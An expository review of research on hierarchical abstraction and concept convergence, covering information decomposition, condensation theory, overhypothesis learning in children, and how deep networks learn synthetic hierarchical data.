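These are three equations with four unknowns, so the theory needs a separate definition of at least one part. Ruthenis expects each part to correspond to an abstraction factor in worlds where abstraction works exactly. But PID gives only the size of each part, and a learner needs the variables themselves.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post warned that a recent impossibility result seems to rule out a general PID in which no part is negative. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*. They give a consistent formula for two sources and show that consistency fails with three or more. In the XOR example, the sources are the bits X, Y and Z, and the target is all three together, which has 2 bits of entropy. Each source gives 1 bit about the target. Any two sources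 are independent and together determine the target, and under a widely used condition, two such sources have no redundant information about it. If no part can be negative, the three 1-bit contributions therefore cannot overlap, so they add up to 3 bits, which is more than the target's 2.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to counting the same synergy more than once, which is also the problem with Ruthenis's pool. They show that with more than three sources, no decomposition of the standard form can be consistent for every subset. Matthias and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, conclude that any PID must give up at least one property that seems fundamental to information theory. The comment's author hoped that splitting the entropy of a set of variables, with no separate target, would be easier. Lyu and colleagues report a modified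 rule of addition that works for three variables, but nobody has proposed one for four or more.

These theorems cover every possible probability distribution, and Ruthenis doubts that they matter much in worlds that abstract well. The toy shop example supports this doubt, since the problem doesn't arise there. But the counterexample needs only two coin flips and a comparison between them. Whether a key fits a lock similarly depends on both the key and the lock, so a theory that excluded such relationships would fail to cover many everyday situations.

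Another comment suggests that a learner could get round the difficulty by treating groups of atoms as its variables, allowing the groups to overlap, and defining "dog" as whatever it can read off each group. The head would be one group and a strand of DNA another. This approach needs only redundancy, though the learner would still have to find the right groups. Ruthenis agreed that the approach seemed more correct than defining synergy separately.

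### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* also doesn't use synergistic variables. It defines a score for how well a set of latents organises some given variables, and proves that learners with good enough scores must largely agree. It doesn't give a procedure for finding concepts.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, explains the score by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The score is the total amount of text fetched. Material that helps answer two questions belongs in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked both. Specific notebooks can also rely on the contents of more general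 ones, because the clerk always fetches those too.

In the mathematical version, the questions are the given variables, the notebooks are latents, and the text is measured in bits of conditional entropy. The score for a set of questions is never lower than the joint entropy of their answers. If the two are equal for every set, the arrangement is a perfect condensation.

The ten factors from the toy shop are a perfect condensation. To answer a question about the ambulance and the racing car, the clerk fetches P, T, C and two private notebooks. Together they contain 13 bits, exactly the joint entropy of the two products. With a separate full description of each product, the clerk would fetch 20 bits. A single compressed file of the whole stock would be as short as possible at 27 bits, but the clerk would need all of it to answer a question about the umbrella, which has only 5 bits. The tags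 matter as well as the contents, as Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) shows with a similar example. If C lacked a tag for the ambulance, the ambulance's own notebook would need a second copy of C, and the clerk would fetch 15 bits for the same question about the two cars.

According to Gillen and Chiang's *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), perfect condensation requires that a learner be able to work out each latent from any one of the variables it contributes to. This is demanding, because it amounts to strong redundancy at every level at once. The XOR bits have no perfect condensation. No two of them share information, so each needs its own notebook, and the total is 3 bits instead of 2. Demski notes that some data cannot be condensed well even approximately, and that the theory does not account for the amount of computation required.

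Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies when two learners have perfect condensations of the same variables. For every set of tags, one learner's latent and all the latents above it together determine the other learner's matching combination. In the toy shop, these combinations are Ruthenis's restored variables. The separate factors need not match. Suppose Alice records C, while Bob records whether each bit of C equals a corresponding bit of T. Anyone who knows T can convert one record into the other, so both learners have the same 7-bit "toy car". But without T, Alice's factor and Bob's have no mutual information. An experimenter who compared two networks one feature at a time could miss this agreement.

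A latent in this theory is "higher" if it contributes to more of the given variables. "Toy" has tags for five products, but the definition doesn't require a learner to build it from "toy car" and "brick toy". Condensation therefore describes the finished arrangement but not how a learner reached it, which is what the construction test is about. However, Demski points out that the given variables can be concepts a learner already has. Condensing a learner's species concepts, for example, would give abstractions over abstractions, and the agreement theorem would apply to them if both learners started from the same species concepts.

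Two learners' latents correspond less closely when the condensation is imperfect. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes results for nearly perfect condensations without giving the proofs. If the sets of variables that different latents contribute to are distinct enough, the two learners' latents match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of one learner's latents determines each of the other's. He expects something similar for a random walk, in which a walker takes many steps left or right at random. One learner records the walker's position at the halfway point, then in the middle of each half, and so on down. Another divides the walk at different points. Both records form a hierarchy and capture the dependence between positions equally well, but their entries don't match, even at the second level. A few entries from one are still enough to estimate an entry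 in the other.

Few experiments have tested the theory on neural networks. Kirchner computed the score for features obtained in different ways, mostly from small language models. One method was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. On artificial data with seven shared yes-or-no properties in a three-level tree, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation, scored much lower. It did better than the autoencoder on a task where the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used its few features to represent individual words. These experiments show that the score can distinguish between ways of extracting features. Kirchner has not tested whether two representations that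 score well contain the same concepts, which is the prediction that matters for convergence.

### Several hierarchies over the same things

Agreement theorems apply to learners that summarise the same variables, but the same things can often be grouped in more than one sensible way. A gear can be grouped with other gears as a kind of object, or with pulleys and shafts as parts of a machine. Ruthenis uses a similar example and treats the two groupings as separate parts of one large partial order.

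Suppose a clock and a mill each contain one gear and one pulley. The two gears share 2 bits about gears, the two pulleys share 2 bits about pulleys, the clock's parts share 2 bits about the clock, and the mill's parts share 2 bits about the mill. The gear latent is an exact natural latent over the two gears, because either gear alone determines it and the gears share no other information. The clock latent is an exact natural latent over the clock's gear and pulley for the same reason. Yet the mutual information between these two latents is zero. A learner that kept only what it knew about the kinds of part could recover nothing about the machines, and vice versa.

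This does not contradict the agreement theorem, because the two latents summarise different pairs of parts. The earlier result about overlapping groups doesn't apply either, because it requires two members in common, and the gears and the clock's parts have only one.

Ruthenis's earlier post has a more familiar case, in which people can be grouped by profession or by political party. The parties cannot be worked out from how the professions are organised. Each grouping can also be extended upwards, with nurses and surgeons grouped as health workers, or socialist and green parties as the left. Two learners might therefore agree about every individual person but form different first-order abstractions, and so share no second-order ones, without either being mistaken.

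Learners can still converge on the whole partial order. Two perfect condensations of the four machine parts must both contain the information about both kinds and both machines, so learners that keep all of this information will converge. But a network with limited capacity may not keep all of it. If its task is to predict how quickly a part wears out, and this depends only on the kind of part, representing the machines won't improve its predictions.

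A learner may also have many overlapping versions of one concept while lacking other concepts entirely. The overlap is the easier part of this objection to answer. In the comments under Part 1, Ruthenis suggests gathering all the latents a learner has found and factoring out what they have in common. Several slightly different versions of "sandwich" would then become a shared core with a small correction for each version.

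Missing concepts are harder to deal with. If a customer in the toy shop never sees the brick castle or the brick ship, the only brick set left is the car, so B becomes one of the car's private details. T and C now always occur together, and the procedure merges them into a single 5-bit factor. This customer has the same 7-bit "toy car" as everyone else but no separate concept of "toy", and no factoring of the customer's latents would produce one. Missing examples can therefore remove a higher level without changing the one below it, which is a reason to expect less agreement on second-order abstractions than on first-order ones, even among learners that follow the same procedure.

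The type of concept may also affect convergence. *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a self-described rough forum post, proposes that nouns and adjectives correspond to latents over different things. A noun such as "mai tai" would be a latent across objects, since close study of one or a few mai tais reveals what most of them are like. An adjective would start from a latent across the features of one object. For example, any small patch of a car's body reveals the car's colour. But "red" has to apply to apples as well as cars. One way to connect them is to look for a latent that works for the features of many different objects, and to treat "red" as one of its values. On that account, an ordinary adjective already depends on comparing the latents of different objects.

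The post suggests that adjectives converge less than nouns, because people choose features partly according to their senses. "Red" may mean little to someone blind from birth, or to a machine with different sensors. A category of objects is harder to miss, because a learner would have to overlook many properties at once. If this is right, a hierarchy of kinds of object is more likely to converge than one based on a single sensory property. The argument doesn't help us choose between professions and political parties, though, since both are nouns with many associated properties. The post also leaves open which latents a learner should hold fixed while looking for others. A learner might find redness after deciding that something is an apple, or it might need to set colour aside before it can see what apples have in common.

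## Abstracting over rules and laws

The hierarchies so far had categories of things, or their properties, at every level. A learner that abstracts over laws, such as those of gravitation and electric force, first has to infer each law from many measurements.

### Laws as variables

Statistical models usually let variables take new values with each observation while the relationships between them stay fixed. Ruthenis proposes dropping this distinction. A relationship that looks fixed within one system can vary across systems, so the laws inferred for many systems can serve as the variables of the next level.

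Springs are a simple case. A learner who hangs weights on one spring finds that it stretches by 1 centimetre for every 5 newtons of force. Another spring needs 8 newtons per centimetre. After a hundred springs, the learner has a hundred laws, which all have the same proportional form and differ only in stiffness. From then on, the learner needs only one measurement to find the law for a new spring. If 6 newtons stretch it by 2 centimetres, 9 newtons will stretch it by 3. Without the common form, the learner could fit any curve through that measurement.

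One of Ruthenis's readers notes that if second-order variables control the relationships between ordinary variables, third-order variables can control the relationships between second-order ones, and so on indefinitely.

### The glider problem

In the springs example, the learner already knows which measurements belong to which spring. Ruthenis uses the Game of Life to show that working out this kind of grouping can be the hard part. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every time step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that fits inside a three-by-three square. Every four steps, it returns to the same shape, one cell further along the diagonal.

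Someone watching the grid sees a single moving object, but the cells that make it up keep changing. After twelve steps the glider occupies a square that doesn't overlap the original one, and the nine cells where it started are all dead. A learner that took those nine cells as its variables would find a glider at first and then nothing. Ruthenis also tried treating the glider as a property of the whole grid, but this quickly became clumsy. The glider persists as a relationship between successive patterns, so even this simple object requires an abstraction over something other than cells.

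Ruthenis attributes the difficulty to the fact that a high-level pattern depends very little on what it is made of. A device that adds two numbers can consist of logic gates, streams of water or star systems that exchange asteroids, so knowing that it adds tells us almost nothing about its parts. Methods for learning structure usually assume many samples from one fixed structure, but here each sample may come with a new structure. For example, when someone turns their head, the image of the same dog falls on a different part of the retina.

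Ruthenis proposes a probability distribution over which abstractions occur together, with simpler worlds treated as more likely. A learner that recognises a dog can then infer what else is likely to exist. At lower levels of abstraction, it expects a head, a heart and probably four legs. It assigns some probability to three legs but almost no probability to twenty heads. At higher levels, the dog is evidence of a species and of a biosphere like Earth's. At the same level, the dog makes an owner or another dog nearby more likely. The learner is inferring which variables exist as well as their values.

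The distribution would also help the learner recognise familiar abstractions in an unfamiliar form. Convolutional image networks can already do this for changes of position, because they apply each learned detector at every place in the image. Ruthenis wants the same ability for a much wider range of changes. The learner would try transformations of the data, starting with the most probable, until it found a pattern it already knew. This search would be hopeless without some restriction on the transformations, because there is always some function that turns the data into any given pattern.

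Ruthenis describes the distribution as something a computer of unlimited power might calculate, so the proposal is far from an algorithm. The proposal also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to agents who agree on the variables, and two learners with different expectations about which abstractions occur together might never agree on those variables.

Another reader suggests that much of the search is unnecessary. In an otherwise empty grid, a learner could pick out the cells that changed during the last thousand steps, and these would trace the glider's path. This works because the background is simple, and a busier grid would need a better filter.

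### Mathematical concepts

Some abstractions over rules don't seem to belong to any particular system. In the 2025 post on mathematical concepts, Ruthenis contrasts "vector", "market" and "agent" with "tree", "human governments" and "my friend Alice". Vectors would be useful even in a universe very unlike ours, whereas trees, in the ordinary sense, are specific to Earth. Ruthenis hoped to build an AI system that could solve problems in mathematics and engineering but had no concepts of the real world, which would require a precise way to tell the two types of concept apart.

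One could call a concept mathematical if axioms can define it without reference to the actual world, but physics has axioms too, and a powerful enough reasoner could define trees from them. One could instead measure how long a description each concept needs. A tree needs a much longer description than a vector because it takes a lot of information to specify where in the universe to look. This would make the difference one of degree, which Ruthenis finds unsatisfying because nothing seems to be halfway between "human" and "agent". When a reader suggested "animal", Ruthenis replied that it clearly belongs with the real-world concepts.

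Ruthenis also considers whether mathematical concepts are those that no event can change. People could cut down every tree, but they can't do anything to vectors. However, if removing all the examples counts as changing a concept, blowing up the Earth would change "market" as well. If it doesn't count, nothing can change "tree" either.

Ruthenis prefers an account based on how often a concept recurs. In a complete inventory of useful concepts, "tree" would appear once, as an abstraction over the trees on Earth, while "market" would appear many times, as part of the descriptions of a shop, a national economy and some biological systems. Ruthenis doesn't count trees in paintings and novels as recurrences, because they are references to the concept made by people who want to communicate about trees, whereas vectors appear in both gravity and fluid flow without anyone putting them there.

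If this account is right, learners form mathematical concepts largely by abstracting over rules. For example, a learner that knew nothing of electric force could still learn the inverse-square form from gravitation and the fading of light with distance. Learners whose surroundings have few objects in common could therefore converge on the same mathematical concepts, but nobody has tested this.

A reader of the post doubted that a learner could learn mathematical concepts without also learning more concrete ones, since it can tell which concepts are abstract only from how they relate to the concrete ones. Ruthenis agreed and said the plan was to train a system on real-world data first, then filter out the real-world concepts.

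### When one model becomes data for the next

Three decades earlier, the physicist James Crutchfield had worked out a procedure for moving up from one level of rules to another. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) considers an observer who tries to predict a stream of measurements. The observer groups together past sequences that lead to the same predictions about the future. Each group is a "causal state", and the states and the probabilities of moving between them make up a model called an ε-machine. A stream that alternates between 0 and 1 needs two states. A series of fair coin flips needs only one, because no past flip helps to predict the next.

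Some streams need more and more states as the observer models them more accurately. When the model approaches the limit of the observer's memory, the observer moves up a level by looking for regularities among groups of the model's states and using those groups as the states of a new type of model. Crutchfield describes the series of increasingly accurate lower-level models as a stream of data for the next level.

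One of Crutchfield's examples uses the logistic map, an equation that repeatedly turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. The observer records a 1 if the number is above one-half and a 0 if it is below. At the setting where chaos begins, the stream never settles into a repeating cycle. A model with 47 states is only an approximation, and better approximations need ever more states. But the states are arranged in a regular way, and two rewriting rules capture the arrangement. For single digits, the rules are to replace each 1 with 10 and each 0 with 11. Starting from 1, they give:

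1 → 10 → 1011 → 10111010 → 1011101010111011

The observer has exchanged an endless list of states for two rules about how the states fit together.

Crutchfield also applies the method to one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Their grids fill with regular background patterns that make moving objects hard to see. The observer must first learn the rule for the background and filter it out. The places where the pattern breaks down then stand out as particles that travel and collide. This is a more general version of the filter that Ruthenis's reader proposed, and it lets the observer find a moving object without tying it to a fixed set of cells.

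Moving from one level to the next isn't fully automatic. In Crutchfield's examples, grouping states was never quite enough, and each new level also needed an extra element, such as a counter or the rewriting rules. Since no one has a complete list of such elements, Crutchfield accepts that some undirected discovery is involved. The levels are also only partially ordered, so there may be several ways to move up from the same model.

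Crutchfield's theory gives a reason to expect less convergence at higher levels, because an observer moves to a higher level only when it runs short of memory. If it runs out and fails to find the next level, it will treat some of the regularity as noise. Two observers of the same data stream could therefore form different second-level abstractions because one has more memory. Crutchfield doesn't regard this as a failure, and notes that houseflies and humans live in the same environment.

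Later research on neural networks has mostly used the lower part of this scheme. *What is computational mechanics?*, an introduction to the field, describes evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent how an observer's beliefs about hidden states should change with each new observation. This evidence concerns the states of a single process, and is little help in judging whether a network groups those states into a further model.

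### Overhypotheses

It is easier to test whether people abstract over rules. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in 1955. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a large stack and finds that each bag contains only one colour, some all black and others all white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of that bag is probably black. One marble would normally be weak evidence, but it is strong here because the person holds what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a belief about bags in general that limits what any particular bag might be like.

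Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could acquire such a belief by ordinary statistical inference. At the first level of their model, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. The second level has two numbers that describe the stack. β is the average proportion of black marbles across all bags, and α measures how mixed the bags are. If α is close to zero, nearly every bag has a single colour. If α is large, every bag resembles the average. For given values of α and β, a learner who has drawn n marbles from a bag, b of them black, should expect the next one to be black with probability

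(b + αβ) / (n + α)

Suppose β is one-half and the learner has drawn one black marble from a new bag. With α = 1, the probability that the next marble is black is 1.5/2, or 75%. With α = 0.02, it is 1.01/1.02, or 99%. Kemp and colleagues report the same figures for two versions of their model. The version that can't learn about bags in general predicts 75%, whatever was drawn from other bags. The full version, which considers all values of α and β, predicts 99% after ten all-black and ten all-white bags.

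If the earlier bags had all been about a quarter black, the same marble would change the prediction much less. With α = 10 and β = 0.25, the probability that the next marble is black is 3.5/11, or 32%, and it takes six black marbles in a row to push it above one-half.

Adults make the same distinction. Kemp and colleagues compare their model with a 1983 study by Nisbett and colleagues, in which participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. The participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Many explained that tribe members resemble each other in skin colour but not in weight.

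How much a learner finds out about bags in general depends on how the marbles it draws are spread across bags. With β = 0.5, the table compares α = 0.1, where nearly all marbles in a bag match, with α = 1. In each row, the learner has drawn 64 marbles, and all marbles from the same bag have matched.

| Marbles drawn | Odds in favour of α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 32 from each of 2 bags | 17 to 1 |
| 2 from each of 32 bags | About 2,200 to 1 |
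| 1 from each of 64 bags | Even |

In their simulations, Kemp and colleagues find that drawing two marbles from each of as many bags as possible is the best way to teach that bags are uniform.

The bottom row shows how this abstraction differs from "tree". In the original forest, any single tree was enough to determine G, but a single marble gives no information about whether bags are uniform. If it is equally likely that each bag has one colour, chosen by a coin flip, or that every marble's colour is a separate coin flip, then two marbles from different bags carry no information about which is true. Two from the same bag carry 0.31 bits, and a full bag of twenty carries almost the whole bit. Whether bags are uniform is therefore a natural latent over bags, because any one bag reveals it and the bags are independent once it is known. Within a bag, however, it is synergistic, since it depends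 on how the marbles compare. A learner therefore has to sort marbles into bags before it can find the rule.

In another simulation, however, Kemp and colleagues' model estimated α and β with fair certainty while its estimates for every individual bag remained uncertain. The model received two marbles from each of 32 bags. The two marbles differed in 22 bags and matched in the other ten, five times in white and five in black. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some abstract knowledge in young children may look innate because children learn it faster than the details beneath it. This possibility complicates the construction test, because a network that acquires a general rule before it has clear lower-level concepts may still have derived the rule by comparing rough early versions of those concepts.

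An extended version of the model also sorts categories into kinds. Kemp and colleagues gave it two categories of solid objects, each with a characteristic shape, and two categories of substances, each with a characteristic material. The data didn't specify which categories belonged together or how many kinds there were. The model separated objects from substances, then generalized a new solid category by shape and a new non-solid one by material. A kind such as "object" is second-order in both senses, because it is a category of categories and has its own rule about what those categories are like.

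These results show what an ideal learner could infer, and Kemp and colleagues make no claim about the mental process. They also give the model separate levels, a prior at the top, and the ability to recognise a new shape as a shape. The results therefore show that a learner already built with a second level can learn what belongs there from modest data, but they do not show whether a learner would develop that level by itself.

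Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, apply the same scheme to whole world models. At the bottom is an instance model, Ω₁, such as a mental map of New York. Above it are more abstract models, Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on, which contain knowledge that carries over to other cities, such as how physical objects behave. Each level makes some versions of the level below more likely than others, and the learner updates all of them on new evidence e:

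P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂ | Ω₃) × …

Ying and colleagues give the example of a player who has mastered one platform game and therefore picks up another quickly. They propose testing AI systems on unfamiliar games because quick learning would be a sign of useful higher-level abstractions. The player must also judge which parts of the old knowledge apply, because a new game may have different physics.

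### Teaching toddlers a rule about names

Children acquire an overhypothesis of this type at about the age of two. When they are shown a new solid object and told its name, they extend the name to things of the same shape, even if the colour and texture differ. Psychologists call this the shape bias. *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) tested whether children could learn the bias from a few examples before it would normally appear.

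Their first experiment had 16 children, about 17 months old, eight of whom received training. Once a week for seven weeks, each trained child played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects. The two objects in a pair had the same shape and the same invented name, such as "zup" or "dax", but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session, and also brought out an object of a different shape and said it was not a zup.

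In week 8, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it, and asked the child to find another among three new objects. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture, so a child who guessed would pick the shape match 33% of the time. In week 9, the children did the same task with objects and names that were new to them.

A second experiment, with 24 children in three groups of eight, varied the training. The first group followed the original procedure with six sessions. The second played with the same pairs but never heard names for them. For the third, the experimenter rearranged the same eight objects into two pairs that matched in colour and two that matched in texture, and gave each pair a name.

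| Training | Correct choices, trained categories | Shape choices, new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Shape pairs with names, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
| No training, first experiment | 36% | 34% |
| Shape pairs with names, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| Shape pairs without names | 62% | 32% |
| Colour and texture pairs with names | 67% | 34% |

A "correct" choice matches the property the trained pair shared, which was colour or texture in the bottom row and shape in the others.

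The rearranged pairs are the best evidence on whether children construct the shape bias from the categories they learn. These children handled the same eight objects and learned their four categories about as well as the others, but formed no general preference for shape, colour or texture. Their training differed in how the objects were grouped and named. If the shape bias came straight from looking at the objects, the rearrangement should have mattered less. The finding fits a learner that compares several categories and keeps what their rules have in common, although a behavioural test can't show how a child represents it. Smith and colleagues describe the bias as trained attention, which could be a habit of looking at shape whenever someone names an object.

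The children who heard no names are harder to explain. They learned that the pairs went together by shape but did not extend the rule to new objects. Smith and colleagues conclude that names are necessary. Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that these children should have succeeded, provided they understood that each pair was a category. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may have noticed the shape of each object without taking the pair to be one kind of thing. On this explanation, the rule is that things of one kind have the same shape, and any learner that studies objects might discover it. Smith and colleagues' explanation implies a rule about vocabulary, that things with the same name have the same shape, which a learner without those names would have no reason to form.

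The training also seemed to affect learning outside the laboratory. According to parents' reports, trained children in the first experiment added an average of 41.4 object names in eight weeks, and untrained children added 13.8. Both groups had started with roughly 16 to 18. There was no such difference for other words, as expected if the children had learned something specific to naming objects. The second experiment makes it less likely that practice with parents at home explains the result, because families in the colour and texture group had very similar visits without the same benefit.

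The study had only eight children in each group, so it needed confirmation, and later results are mixed. *Week-long practice matching 2D objects by shape improves 3D shape bias* (Carvalho and Smith, 2018) reports that children who played a shape-matching game on an iPad at home for a week showed a stronger shape bias for solid objects and faster vocabulary growth. *Late talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (Zuniga-Montanez and Krott, 2024) describes an experiment with fourteen children whose vocabulary was developing slowly, split at random between shape training and a control group. After seven sessions, the shape group extended the trained names by shape, a large effect, but they did not extend unfamiliar names in the same way, and their vocabulary did not grow faster. The sample was small and the children were not typical, so this study doesn't overturn the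 original result, but it shows that learning several rules of the same form need not lead a child to the general rule.

These results don't show whether different learners would arrive at the same rule. Smith and colleagues chose shape, and the children were already learning English, in which most early nouns for objects refer to things of similar shape. A child who picks up the shape bias might be discovering a fact about objects or adopting the habits of nearby adults. Kemp and colleagues cite a study which suggests that the choice of rule is not entirely arbitrary. Samuelson tried to teach one group of children a shape bias and another a material bias, and only the first group learned the bias it was taught. But both groups had grown up hearing nouns organised mostly by shape, so the experiment can't separate what is easy for any learner from what was already familiar to these children.

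## Networks trained on data with a known hierarchy

Researchers can examine the internals of an artificial network, which they can't do with a toddler. If they also generate the training data, they know in advance which levels of the hierarchy the network could learn.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out exactly how one simple type of network, a deep linear network, learns a hierarchy. The network has two layers of adjustable weights and uses only multiplication and addition. A single layer could compute everything the two layers can, but the two-layer network learns things in a different order.

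Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The network receives an item's name and has to output its properties. Singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength s, called its singular value. Each item has three properties. It shares two with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. The pattern that separates animals from plants therefore has a squared strength of 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the pattern that separates the canary from the salmon has a squared strength of 3 − 2 = 1.

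Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. During training,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a appears because each pattern has to pass through both layers, so a change to one layer does little while the weights in the other are small. From a small starting value ε, the pattern reaches half its final strength after about (τ/2s) ln(s/ε). A network with one layer lacks this factor, and all its patterns reach half strength at about the same time. The table uses a starting value of one-millionth.

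| Pattern | Singular value | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 2.8τ | 0.7τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.1τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 0.7τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 0.7τ |

The two-layer network therefore learns in stages. After the second stage, it can tell animals from plants but treats the canary and the salmon as the same average animal. It gives "a salmon can fly" a value of 0.5, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and this value falls toward 0 only when the network learns the third pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones.

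The stages also affect how the network generalises. Suppose it learns a new fact about the canary by adjusting only the weights that lead from its internal representation to the new property. It will then extend the fact to other items in proportion to how similar their representations are to the canary's:

| Patterns learned so far | Fact extended to salmon | Fact extended to oak |
|---|---|---|
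| What all items have in common | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animals against plants | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Ruthenis imagined the reverse order, from species up to "tree". The experimenter supplied kinds such as canary and salmon as inputs, so if "animal" is an abstraction over those abstractions, the network was given the lower level. A nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues use for comparison had to find a middle level as well. It separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, then individual items. It cannot have built "animal" from "bird" and "fish", because it didn't yet distinguish birds from fish when it formed that category.

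Only unusual data would reverse this order. In a balanced tree of eight items, where animals divide into birds and fish, and plants into trees and flowers, the middle level has a larger singular value than the top level only if birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants. Saxe and colleagues suggest that data of roughly this type may be why people learn names such as "bird" before "animal".

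A network can also miss a category altogether. Suppose that a world has N₀ items and N₁ features, and that K₀ of the items tend to share K₁ of the features. The network learns this category only if

SNR × K₀K₁ / √(N₀N₁) > 1

where SNR measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 shared features scores 1.26, and the network finds it. A category of 30 items with 30 features scores 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

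Deep linear networks thus pass the presence test for categories above this threshold but fail the construction test. The evidence on use is partial because, although a new fact spreads from one member of a category to another, nobody edited the category and then queried its members. Convergence depends on the size of the initial weights. Networks that start with different small random weights develop different individual neurons but almost identical similarities between items. Networks that start with large weights can solve the task equally well even when their similarities between items differ. The architecture has a single internal layer and no built-in levels, so the hierarchy comes entirely from the data.

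*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper that cites this theory, attributes a similar structure in language models to word co-occurrence. If this is right, the network may only be reproducing a hierarchy already present in the co-occurrence counts.

### Groups of interchangeable symbols

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses data whose higher levels appear only in combinations of lower ones, whereas the broad categories in the data above are visible in the properties of single items. Its Random Hierarchy Model is an artificial grammar that replaces a class label with one of m different strings of s symbols, then replaces each of these symbols with one of m strings of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The experimenter draws the rules at random, provided that no string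 has two possible parents. Strings with the same parent are synonyms, and swapping them never changes the class.

Suppose there are eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms for each symbol, strings of two symbols and three levels. Every input is then 8 symbols long, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A learner that knew the synonyms could replace the 8 symbols with 4, then 2, and finally the class label. It can find the synonyms by counting:

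1. Take a pair of symbols at one position, such as the start of the input, and count how often the pair appears in each class.
2. Do the same for every other pair at that position. Synonyms have the same parent, so their true class frequencies are identical. Other pairs nearly always differ, because random rules make each symbol more common in some classes than in others.
3. Group the pairs whose frequencies match, and replace each group with a single new symbol.
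4. Repeat the procedure on the shorter sequence.

This works only if the differences between groups are larger than the random variation in the counts. With v symbols per level, the class frequencies typically differ by a fraction √(mv/mᴸ) of their average, which is 0.35 in the example. With P training examples and n classes, the random variation is about √(nmv/P). The two are equal when

P = n × mᴸ

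This case therefore needs about 4,096 training examples, or 0.02% of the possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the number to about 33,000, out of 280 trillion possible inputs. In experiments, deep networks needed close to the predicted number, while networks with one hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

To see how the deep networks solved the task, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed. In a convolutional network trained on the example above, swapping the lowest-level synonyms barely changed the activations from the second layer onwards. Swapping synonyms one level up barely changed them from the third layer onwards, and the pattern continued to the top, with each layer discarding the choice between synonyms at one more level.

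This is good evidence for construction, although Cagnetta and colleagues did not suppress the lower groups to see whether the higher ones would disappear. It is also some evidence for use, because the network's answers depend on treating synonyms alike. The architecture helped, since the convolutional networks had one more layer than the grammar had levels and combined neighbouring symbols first, but the network still had to learn which strings were synonyms. Fully connected networks, which are not built to combine neighbouring symbols first, also learned the task if they had enough layers.

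The symbols in this grammar aren't quite natural latents. A hidden symbol satisfies a form of mediation, because once it is known, the exact string beneath it gives no further information about the class. But it fails strong redundancy. In the example, a hidden symbol has 3 bits of entropy, and seeing one of the two symbols beneath it provides only about 0.7 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell's agreement theorem therefore does not directly apply to the second-order abstractions these networks learned.

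Cagnetta and colleagues also built a version of the grammar in which every string at every level is equally common in all classes, so single parts give no information about the class. The class is then purely synergistic, as in the XOR example. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs, especially with more than two symbols per level. Ruthenis's procedure depends on finding synergistic variables, but these networks could find a hierarchy only when small parts of the input gave some information about its upper levels.

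### From class labels to prediction

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses the same grammar to study networks that predict the last symbol of a sequence from the others. Like language models, these networks learn without class labels, so their only clues to the hierarchy are correlations between symbols. The grammar's rules must forbid some combinations, because if every sequence were allowed, the symbols would be independent and there would be nothing to learn.

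These correlations weaken with distance in the tree: each further level separating two symbols divides their squared correlation by m², or by 64 if m is 8. A network therefore learns links between close neighbours first and learns the hierarchy from the bottom up. In the classification experiments, by contrast, networks needed about the same number of training examples to learn every level.

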